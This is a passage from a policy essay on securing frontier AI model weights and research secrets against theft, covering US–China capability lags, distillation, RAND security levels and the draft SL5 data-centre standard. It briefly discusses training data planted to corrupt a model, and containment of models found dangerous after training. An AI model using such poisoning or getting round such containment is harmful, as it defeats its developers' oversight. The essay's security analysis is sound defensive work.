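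| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

These lags show no clear trend, although one widely reported figure suggests that the gap has nearly closed. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent is the gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on that one test, and it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

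The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so nobody outside can test them. AISI, however, thinks that its own setup slightly underestimates the open models. A lag of six to eight months seems a fair guess, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likewise puts China six and a half months behind. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

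American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores of 155.9 and 155.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks after that. Meta's first model of that year, released in April, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. One American company would therefore gain very little general ability by stealing another's released model, so the case for guarding weights depends on the risk of theft by those who are further behind.

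A lead of six to eight months is short compared with the year and a half or more that SL4 would take, according to one of the experts Harris and Harris interviewed. But a security programme that takes two years protects the lead that exists two years from now and every lead after that. Some people overlook this when they conclude that such a short lead is not worth protecting.

### Why a lead of the same length can gain value

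A six-month lead is worth more when AI capabilities improve faster. Some of the clearest data come from a Lyptus Research study reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus measured how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks that AI models can manage. It found that this time had doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind the frontier.

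A 5.7-month lead has become more valuable as progress has sped up. The leader can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower can at the slower pace, and twice as long at the faster pace.

If the pace stays the same, whether a lead gains value depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the leader can manage three-hour tasks and the follower 90-minute ones. Two doublings later, the leader is at twelve hours and the follower at six. The lead is now worth four times as much to someone who values a model by the hours of human work it replaces, but as a ratio it is still a factor of two. People who argue that leads gain value mostly have the difference in hours in mind, usually without saying so.

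The change is smaller for general ability. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher on Epoch's index than the first GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, a gain of 0.8 points a month. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the gain was a little under one point a month. At those rates, the value of a six-month lead rose from about 5 points to about 6, which is too small an increase to justify restructuring a company.

Averages can hide abilities that the leader has and the follower lacks entirely. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. A thief who had taken one of those American models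 would have gained an ability that Kimi K3 lacked. That advantage disappears once open models can do the same, so a lead stays valuable only if the leader keeps gaining new abilities.

A lead can also be valuable because it lets the leader slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. By that standard, a month of lead allows a month of slowing down however fast AI improves, and it becomes more valuable only if there is more to be careful about. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and in practice they seemed to think a larger lead is always better. The harm from losing a month of lead to theft is hard to estimate because nobody has said how they would use that month.

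### AI systems that do AI research

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research for the thief, and there is now some evidence on how close models are to having that ability.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a reason for some caution. The company also found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

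The two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require half of the work to take no time. The real speedup is presumably smaller than 1.35, because Claude's share does take time and many experiments have to wait for chips. On these figures, stolen weights would have sped up a thief's research modestly in mid-2026. But Claude's share of the work rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, so the effect may not stay modest for long.

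Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay on whether companies with fewer chips can compete, describes the current gains from AI-assisted research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It predicts that these gains will grow within a few years. Companies with the most chips could then widen their lead by running more copies of the best models, even if their rivals' share of the world's chips stayed the same.

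A six-month lead represents much more progress when research moves faster. At 1.35 times the normal speed, the leader makes about eight months of ordinary progress in that time, and at three times the normal speed it makes 18. The evidence so far supports the direction of Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it comes from a period when AI had barely begun to speed up research.

### A theft just before the lockdown

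Suppose a developer plans to lock down its weights once its models start to do serious research. Thieves copy the newest model a month before the lockdown is complete. Models the developer builds after the lockdown are safe, but the thieves already have one that can do research.

How much the late security helps depends on how fast each side moves. An ordinary month is the progress a developer makes in a month without AI help. Suppose the leader was eight ordinary months ahead before the theft and now works at three times the ordinary speed. The thief catches up immediately, and its speed after that depends mostly on how many chips it has. The table shows how long the leader needs to rebuild its lead, with and without a 10 per cent slowdown from the new security.

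| Thief's speed after the theft | Time to rebuild, no slowdown | Time to rebuild, 10 per cent slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (too few chips to use the model for research) | 4 months | 4.7 months |
| 1.5 | 5.3 months | 6.7 months |
| 2.4 | 13 months | 27 months |
| 3 (as many chips as the leader) | Never | Never; the leader falls behind |

A late lockdown still helps a lot if the thief has few chips, because it stops the thief from stealing later models. The leader then recovers its lead in about half a year. If the thief has nearly as many chips as the leader, the lead is already gone by the time of the lockdown and may never return.

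Even in the second row, the theft does lasting harm. After six months with the slowdown, the leader is about seven ordinary months ahead. It would have been about 18 ahead if there had been no theft and its rival had kept working at the ordinary speed. The loss is also greatest right after the theft, which may be when the leader wants time to test a model that does research on its own.

Theft is also most likely in the last weeks before a lockdown, because the model is better than any before it and a thief who can see the new buildings and guards knows the chance to steal it is about to end. A lead of six to eight months would run out during the two years it takes to complete a secure building, so a developer can avoid this risk only by starting slow security work, such as construction, before the model exists, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

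The scenario depends heavily on the stolen model speeding up research a lot. If the model makes research only 1.35 times as fast, the thief closes the gap by eight months once and gains little after that. A developer that locks down after building such a model, but before building one that triples research speed, therefore loses much less than one that locks down after the stronger model.

### What stolen insights save

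Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that knows everything discovered over the past year needs roughly a third of the computing power it would need without that knowledge. The table applies this to a training run that would cost $1 billion without the stolen insights.

| Insights the thief was missing | Cost with them | Saving |
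|---|---|---|
| Six months' worth | $577 million | $423 million |
| One year's worth | $333 million | $667 million |
| Two years' worth | $111 million | $889 million |

The second year of insights saves much less money than the first, because the first already removes most of the cost. A thief that still spends the full $1 billion gets the equivalent of a $3 billion run with one year of insights and a $9 billion run with two.

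Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms and more chips together increase effective computing power about 15-fold a year, so a threefold gain is worth only about five months of progress at the frontier, and a ninefold gain is worth almost ten.

A thief also needs many insights to make up for a lack of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If new insights make chips three times as productive each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips needs a little over two years' worth of the leader's secret insights to catch up.

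American companies probably don't have two years' worth of secrets. At 15-fold growth a year, a lag of six and a half months is about a fourfold gap in effective computing power. If the Chinese companies have a tenth of the chips and are only a factor of four behind, they must already get more out of each chip than their American rivals do. They may have few important techniques left to steal, or distillation may be making up for those they lack. The calculation is rough because spending on chips is not the same as spending on training, but it suggests that they would gain less from stealing secrets than the table implies.

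Techniques also spread without theft. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several competitors followed within months. Stealing a technique therefore saves a developer only the time until it would have worked out the technique anyway, plus the cost of the experiments needed to do so. That cost can be large. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

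The threefold figure may also be out of date, because its data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch thinks reasoning gave a much larger boost than most innovations. It estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its competitor to o1, with a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used, although the o1 figure is speculative. A single technique that cut computing needs tenfold would be worth about two years of insights at the threefold rate. But Epoch notes that some of the best techniques, including the design behind today's language models, save more computing power in larger training runs. A thief with few chips would save less than average from those techniques.

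### When stolen weights would lose value

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord described a future in which securing weights matters less. He began with reports that much bigger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Developers had found that they could also improve their models by spending more computing power on each answer. Ord's rule of thumb was that ten times more computing power per answer helps as much as about five times more in the main stage of training.

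Suppose training stays at GPT-4's level and developers spend 100 times more on running their models. By Ord's rule, the models perform as if training had grown 25-fold. But the weights are no more valuable than before, since stealing them only saves the thief the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That cost falls about fourfold a year, so a $100 million saving today would be worth $25 million next year and about $6 million the year after.

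The thief also has to pay to run the model. If training costs $100 million and heavy use costs $50 million a year, stealing the weights saves two-thirds of the first year's bill. If running costs rise 100-fold to $5 billion, stealing the weights saves 2 per cent. A developer could also run only a hundredth as many copies at once, so a newly finished model would have less effect on its first day.

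Ord also described the opposite case, in which developers spend the extra computing power during training. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. At each step the program used a long search to find better moves than it could find without one, and training then taught it to find those moves without searching. DeepMind repeated this process many times. Ord thought that if language models can improve in the same way, their abilities could grow explosively. Their weights would also store the results of a great deal of computation, which a thief who stole the weights would not have to repeat.

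The first of Ord's conditions, a plateau in training, held in part until the summer of 2025. Epoch's estimates, which it labels as speculative, put GPT-5's training compute at about three times that of GPT-4, which was released almost two and a half years earlier. At the old growth rate of fivefold a year, GPT-5 would have used nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4. But xAI's Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4, so training did not plateau at every company. American companies have been building huge data centres since then, which suggests that they are not planning for a plateau.

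His second condition, that running costs dominate, has not held for a developer's total spending. Epoch found that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. The condition also does not hold for a thief with a narrow purpose. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with a leading closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. At those prices, a thief can easily afford to attack a few hundred companies.

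Running costs matter far more to a thief who wants to do AI research or serve a whole country. Performance rises with spending, as Ord expected. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from three-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks when it could use five times as many tokens. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, so a Chinese thief using all of China's chips could run about a sixteenth as many copies of a stolen American model as American companies could. Limits on China's access to chips therefore protect the leader even after a theft. Epoch notes that Chinese companies can get around some of these limits by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. China may also eventually make enough chips of its own.

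Ord's argument is a good reason to doubt that weights must gain value, and running costs may still outgrow everything else. But developments since then look more like a mixture of his two cases, and the growing use of AI in research is shifting that mixture towards the second.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

Distillation requires only a large number of a model's answers, so it is much easier than breaking into a data centre. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that distilling DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 billion. OpenAI charges $4.50 per million output tokens for one of its small models. Even at ten times that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $4.5 million, a small fraction of GPT-4's training cost.

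Distillation works well up to a point. A somewhat smaller model distilled from R1 scored 62 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1 itself, but a tiny version scored only 34 per cent. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on anything else. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company match the frontier with several times less computing power, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap. Reasoning also seems to require large amounts of trial and error in training, which a company can't get from someone else's answers.

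People disagree about how much China's AI progress owes to distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China's apparent progress depends largely on abilities taken from American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argued that distillation contributed at most a small part of that model's strength, and that its developer, Moonshot AI, had scaled up known methods well. If the committee is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by policing their own customers, without any new data centres, but if Interconnects is right, neither that nor guarding weights will hold China back very much.

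Kimi K3 came third on one index of general ability, but AISI and CAISI found it well behind American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a rival that trains on their answers learns little about hacking. A rival that stole the weights would get the model without the safeguards that its developer runs around it.

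Distillation therefore lowers the value of stealing a model only if outsiders can buy access to it. Developers that limit access to their strongest models, or get better at catching customers who copy them, need better security for their weights because a determined rival then has fewer alternatives to theft.

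## Expert estimates of how long strong security takes

If models keep gaining value, the best time to start on security depends on how long the work takes. In the worked example, a developer whose models doubled in value every year had to start at once if its programme would take longer than about 19 months. No company has publicly shown that it can protect a frontier model at SL5, so estimates of how long this takes come from people who have protected other things, such as government secrets, and from people who work on security at AI companies.

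### What RAND's experts would build

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on model weights. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more used to work at such companies. Six worked on information security in government, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

With the experts' help, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It looked for real cases of each and, where none was public, relied on the experts' word or on similar attacks. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. This rule is cautious, because an attack that looks only slightly feasible for a criminal gang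 still adds a defence to SL3. But RAND thought its list could still understate the danger, since spy agencies have methods outsiders have not discovered.

The table shows some of what the top three levels require. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for models in production use |
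| Access | Staff use a narrow software interface, and several people approve sensitive steps | Special hardware at every outside interface | Nobody enters unsupervised |
| Hardware | Security-minded purchasing | Audited devices, and confidential computing | Parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
| People | A programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests, and vetted investors | Personal protection for those who handle sensitive material |
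| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Confidential computing keeps a model encrypted until it reaches a protected area of the chip, which even the machine's administrator can't read.

RAND gave almost no timelines for this work, writing only that some of the efforts needed for SL5 "may require years". It generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises a company that must climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures from the higher levels immediately, alongside the basics.

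The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. At the other, some thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Both extremes weaken the case for an early start on SL5. If SL3 is enough, a developer can skip the shielded buildings and special chips, and their long preparation times don't matter. If nothing is enough, the same buildings and chips are a waste of money. An early start makes sense only if SL5 would stop many attacks that SL3 would not, or at least make them much more expensive. This seems likely, since eight of RAND's 38 attacks are probably out of reach for criminals but not for states. But some well-qualified people disagree, and RAND reports the range of their views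 without saying how many held each one.

They also disagreed about individual measures. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on the speed of outgoing data extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them useless and very harmful to ordinary work. The most controversial measures were generally those that would reduce productivity the most. Few companies had tried them on AI research, so there was little experience to settle the disagreement.

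### Protecting ideas takes different work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this method to algorithmic insights in July 2026. They used expert interviews, a workshop and a literature search, and looked for gaps in the 2024 scheme. They found 44 ways to steal an insight and defined five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker.

Many of the easiest attacks involve no hacking. The experts rated spying on people and exploiting weaknesses in how companies handle staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold a complete secret.

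At the two lowest levels, this requires little more than good corporate practice. The third adds formal secrecy labels, separate networks and a programme against insider threats. The top two require isolated, shielded offices, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and whom researchers may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these limits to hurt research more than protecting weights does, since a company can lock up a file without restricting everyone's conversations. They also say that some measures might need government support and years of preparation, and they advise companies that may eventually want such protection to plan the slow parts now.

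They don't claim that every insight deserves it. A company might reasonably want level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are mainly after the weights.

Compartmentalisation also protects less the later it starts. A company can write the rules within weeks, but it can't make people forget what they already know. If it discovers useful techniques at a steady rate, each month of delay permanently adds about the same number of secrets that too many people know.

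### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's description of SL5 into engineering requirements. They worked with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Their first draft (version 0.1, March 2026) mainly covers the measures that take years to prepare and leaves most other controls to later versions.

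They have in mind the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, with expertise years ahead of anything public and access that a state has built up over decades. They want to stop it from stealing or sabotaging model weights, important research or the models' outputs.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, smaller isolated networks called "weight enclaves" hold the machines that train, run or directly study the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs there interactively. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run experiments in the larger network outside the enclaves.

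Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. This limit has to work even if an attacker has beaten every other defence and nobody has noticed. The draft doesn't specify the exact speed. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in 23 days at one megabyte a second. Copying them at ten kilobytes a second would take more than six years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

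But ten kilobytes a second is also only about 2,500 tokens of plain text. If one copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, the enclave can send out the output of only 50 copies. A company that wants thousands of AI researchers would find that crippling. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-intensive work inside the enclave and sending out only results or high-level plans, without the models' intermediate reasoning. This might well be enough, but a company would have to redesign its research around the limit.

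Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer over the limit must travel on encrypted disks. These rules might make it impossible for a developer to train one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions.

**Chips.** AI chips need new security features. They must be able to stop the computer they are plugged into from reading their memory, encrypt what they send to other chips, refuse unsigned code, and detect physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and that commercial suppliers did not promise protection against physical attacks.

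For buildings, the draft borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with shielding against stray radio signals and filters on the power supply. The draft forbids windows unless safety codes require them. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

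**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. They go through background checks and interviews, which the company repeats every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and that its vetting may not be enough against such an attacker.

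### Readiness by 2028 or 2029

Thiergart and colleagues recommend that by 2028 or 2029, a company should be able to switch on SL5 within six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts their project, gives a range of three to six months.

Taken literally, this would put SL5 in place between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, so their plan could finish up to two years after the arrival of the systems it is meant to prepare for. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks SL5 will probably come too late if companies stay on their present path.

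The six months that activation takes also matter. Anthropic's models led less than 1 per cent of the company's research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. A developer on the same trend that started activation in February would have finished in August, while one that waited until the share reached 26 per cent would finish in February 2027, after half a year of exposure at a much more dangerous stage. Readiness therefore works only if someone is willing to start activation on the basis of a forecast, before the danger is obvious.

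It also goes out of date. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a secure building large enough for all of a developer's training this year would hold a fifth of it next year and a twenty-fifth the year after. The decline would be slower in practice, because newer chips do more work in the same space. Even so, a company that builds one secure site and puts all its later compute in ordinary ones will soon stop being ready.

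In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, Sella Nevo proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, with the American government paying for much of the work. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that if national security came to depend on protecting AI from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be "years away" from being able to do it.

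Under his plan, government agencies would study what a secure data centre needs and then build small pilots that run finished models but don't train large new ones. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and run them with companies, much like its national laboratories.

Nevo doubts that the market will do this, since a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind competitors if it alone spends heavily. He also argues that readiness does not in itself slow AI down. This is mostly right about the working rules, which stay out of force, but less so about everything else. Secure buildings cost more and may open later, and designing them takes engineers away from other work.

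### Which measures are slow, and why

Thiergart and colleagues warn against retrofitting security measures late. The measures they discuss are slow for different reasons, and a company can avoid some of the delays more easily than others.

| Measure | Main cause of delay | Partial way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings | Shielding and barriers belong in the original construction | Small sites, or shielded racks |
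| Security features in chips | Makers fix the design before manufacturing starts | Use only pre-checked software on existing chips |
| Trusted supply chains | Suppliers have suppliers of their own | Inspect parts, and use two makers for critical devices |
| Vetted staff | Checks take time, and companies lack government records | Give fewer people access |
| Screening data for hidden attacks | Nobody knows how to do it reliably | None yet |

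Buildings take a long time partly because the requirements for them are still unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own building, room or just a rack. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a study of threats and security gaps by the American standards agency, was still a first public draft in July. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank on AI policy, treats data center security as a matter of decisions made during planning, construction and operation. A developer that chooses its site and layout without considering security has already made some of those decisions badly.

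The company may be able to undo more of that later than the warning about retrofitting suggests. Nevo's plan starts with a study that would, among other things, assess which existing data centres could be converted. Conversion might be fairly easy if a room with shielded racks is enough, but if the whole building needs shielding, the company will probably have to build a new one.

Securing chips is slow because the maker has to include security features before "tapeout", when it sends the finished design to the factory. The effect of a delay therefore depends on when it happens. Suppose a maker finishes one new design a year. A month's delay usually changes nothing, but one time in twelve it makes the features miss the deadline and arrive a year late, so on average a month's delay still sets them back a month. But a company that knows the deadline is a few weeks away has a very good reason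 to hurry, and much less reason just after the deadline has passed.

Software can replace one of the missing features. A developer could run only bundles of operations that it has checked in advance, so an attacker can't combine harmless-looking steps to leak data. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes programming harder.

Supply chains are slow to secure because a data centre contains parts from a huge number of firms, and the developer may not know who supplies its suppliers. IAPS and Nevo both want the American government to begin by mapping the supply chains. Moving production to trusted factories would take much longer. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the draft standard, said in a 2025 talk that there was no time for that, and she wanted other safeguards to make up for it (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*).

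Much of the delay in screening staff comes from law and bureaucracy. Thiergart thought American security clearances were too slow for AI companies, which also depend on many foreign engineers who could not easily get clearance. Nevo thinks better screening may require changes in employment law, though he notes that nuclear power already offers a precedent.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Outside data may contain text or code that an enemy has planted to corrupt a model during training. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to isolate and screen all outside data, but they admit that current methods fail against skilled attackers and that solving the problem will take breakthroughs. Nobody can estimate how long those will take. Starting the research early might help, but it would be wrong to treat 2028 or 2029 as a realistic date for this part of SL5.

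Other measures are much quicker. A company can cut the number of people who may read the weights, require two people to approve a transfer, and delete stray copies. It can also force staff to use models through an interface that never reveals the weights, and log whatever they do. Most of this involves software and rules that the company already controls, so it could take weeks or months. (AI may make it faster still, since much of it is programming.)

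Preparation time isn't a concern for the quick measures, but there is still reason to adopt them now. Many of them belong to SL3, and a company without them is vulnerable to criminals today.

### A secure data centre with today's technology

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) seems to contradict much of this. It describes an SL5 building that companies or governments can construct today with proven technology, although RAND had declared SL5 impossible two years earlier.

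This is because the new design does far less. It protects trained models while they answer questions. It divides the system into strictly separate parts, some of them linked by data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified, which is realistic because each component has very few functions.

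In return, the building has limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND's earlier assessment covered what was possible in 2024 for the full range of AI work, and it stressed that nobody could use standard products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state.

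An AI company could not do its research in such a building, because researchers change their software constantly. The building also does nothing to protect a model during training, when a thief could copy the weights from the training cluster. Nevo suggests that pilot sites of this kind could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. This would be useful, but the developer would have to move the model quickly, and someone might already have copied it.

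Such buildings are not yet ready to use, and RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes now. Its report still matters to the argument about timing because it suggests that this part of SL5 requires engineering and construction but no new scientific discovery. A government that wants a few such buildings therefore gains little by waiting for better technology, and it has no good reason to wait until the problem of securing AI research is fully solved.

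### Brundage on why learning favours an early start

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues against people who think that nobody can protect AI from states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of what they say, and even thinks some extreme measures could do more harm than good by destroying the conversation and openness that gave a company its lead.

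He proposes protecting less. A company would let questions and answers through but keep the weights inside, and it would not try to guard most algorithmic secrets. He thinks these secrets matter largely because they help a company produce better weights or use them better, and that a rival needs chips to exploit them. This is a sensible compromise, but it helps little if the rival has plenty of chips.

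To show that strong security can work, he cites nuclear weapons, which governments keep both usable and well guarded, and the secret keys that underpin secure websites. The keys are the better comparison, because billions of people depend on them every day and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. But keys are tiny and seldom change, while a developer has to run its model weights on thousands of chips and replace the weights every few months, which gives an attacker many more opportunities.

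Brundage also expects security to get cheaper as companies and governments share research and test it in pilots, though he admits that nobody knows how steeply the cost will fall. A falling price was a reason to wait in the worked example, but whether it supports delay here depends on why the price falls.

Suppose each doubling in the number of secure data centres cuts the cost of the next one by 20 per cent. If the first costs $1 billion, the second costs $800 million, the fourth $640 million and the eighth $512 million. If nobody builds any for three years, the first still costs $1 billion, because in this example only building lowers the cost.

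Learning takes time as well as money. If engineers need three rounds of building a prototype, attacking it and fixing it, and each round takes nine months, the design takes 27 months. A developer that starts late can't use a bigger budget to run the third round before it knows the results of the first. This is a better argument for starting early than the claim that security is hard, and it applies especially to small pilots, which are cheap.

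The case for investing early does not necessarily hold for any one company. The first company to build pays $1 billion, and the eighth pays about half as much for the same protection, so each has a reason to let others go first. Brundage therefore wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared research and publish the results, and Nevo wants the government to build the first pilots.

Confidential computing shows how uneven the learning can be. In 2024 RAND's experts thought it achievable soon but not yet ready for production. When Brundage wrote, he thought the available versions could not handle full-sized models. VentureBeat has since reported an industry survey in which 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were running pilots. The survey came partly from a consortium that promotes the technology, and ordinary business use is weak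 evidence that it can protect frontier weights. Still, the trend suggests that AI companies can get some security features by waiting for the market to supply them.

They probably can't get all of them that way. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still came with no guarantee of protection against physical attack. Most business customers don't expect a foreign state to open up their servers, so chip makers have little reason to add such protection until AI companies ask for it.

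### How much weight expert opinion can bear

The statements about timing are fairly consistent, but they are not all the same kind of statement.

| Who | What has to be ready | Time given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Some of the work for SL5 | Possibly years | Judgement |
| Expert quoted by Harris and Harris, 2025 | SL4 | At least 1.5 to 2 years | Estimate |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Readiness for SL5 | Within three years | Target |
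| Nevo | A national programme towards SL5 | 2 to 3 years | Plan |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Readiness for SL5 | 2028 or 2029 | Target |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, July 2026 | Some of the strongest protection for insights | Possibly years | Judgement |

Targets reflect what people hope to achieve as much as how long they expect the work to take. In the same talk, Thiergart said that the infrastructure for SL5 needed to be ready in one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late. Both figures are based on when she thought protection would become necessary, so they aren't estimates of how long it would take to build.

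These sources also share contributors, so their agreement partly reflects the same people's views. Nevo led the 2024 study, wrote the sprint proposal and helped write the 2026 report on insights. The security experts Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables advised both the 2024 study and the SL5 draft.

Many of these experts would also benefit if others took their advice. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts which AI security projects mattered most. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could expand its market. One of these recommendations, a specification for top-quality security testing, came second for cost-effectiveness. RAND had independent reviewers look for such bias, which helps, but the reviewers couldn't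 change which experts the authors had asked.

The experts also have interests besides money. Thiergart previously led research on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and her current project aims partly to buy time for work on making AI safe, according to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*. Someone who wants to contain dangerous AI has a further reason to favour strong security, while staff at AI companies have the opposite incentive because they would have to work under the restrictions. It is therefore unclear which way the group leans overall.

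Experts in the same study ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, but neither of these slow measures was in the top five for cost-effectiveness. Those five were a library of security resources, the testing specification, incident response plans, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and an analysis of how AI might attack its own systems. People could write most of these in months. Gekker and colleagues did not ask how the ranking would change if a company had to order its hardware three years ahead, so the result doesn't refute the case for starting early on chips and buildings. But it does suggest that an early start should not take money from the quick measures.

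These experts deserve the most trust when they explain why a task is slow. Many have bought secure hardware, run vetting programmes or defended companies against states, and outsiders can check some of their reasons, such as the need to change a chip before it is manufactured. Their estimates of the total time deserve less trust because nobody has done the whole job. Their views on how much SL5 would improve safety deserve the least, because RAND's own interviewees disagreed most about that.

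The expert estimates offer almost no evidence on whether security work takes longer or costs more the later it starts, because none of them measured this. Security experts also have no special knowledge of whether models will keep gaining value. Thiergart's target moved from about May 2028 to a range of 2028 to 2029 within ten months, which is too vague to show whether the remaining work was shrinking or growing. A pilot site with a published schedule and budget would provide more evidence about preparation time than further interviews.

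## Experiments on AI-assisted attack and defence

As AI makes attackers more capable, a developer has to do more to stay at the same RAND security level. But AI can also do security work, so each piece of that work may cost less. Whether a given level of protection becomes more or less expensive depends on which effect is bigger, and experiments have measured how much AI helps attackers much better than how much it helps defenders.

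### How fast AI models are improving at hacking

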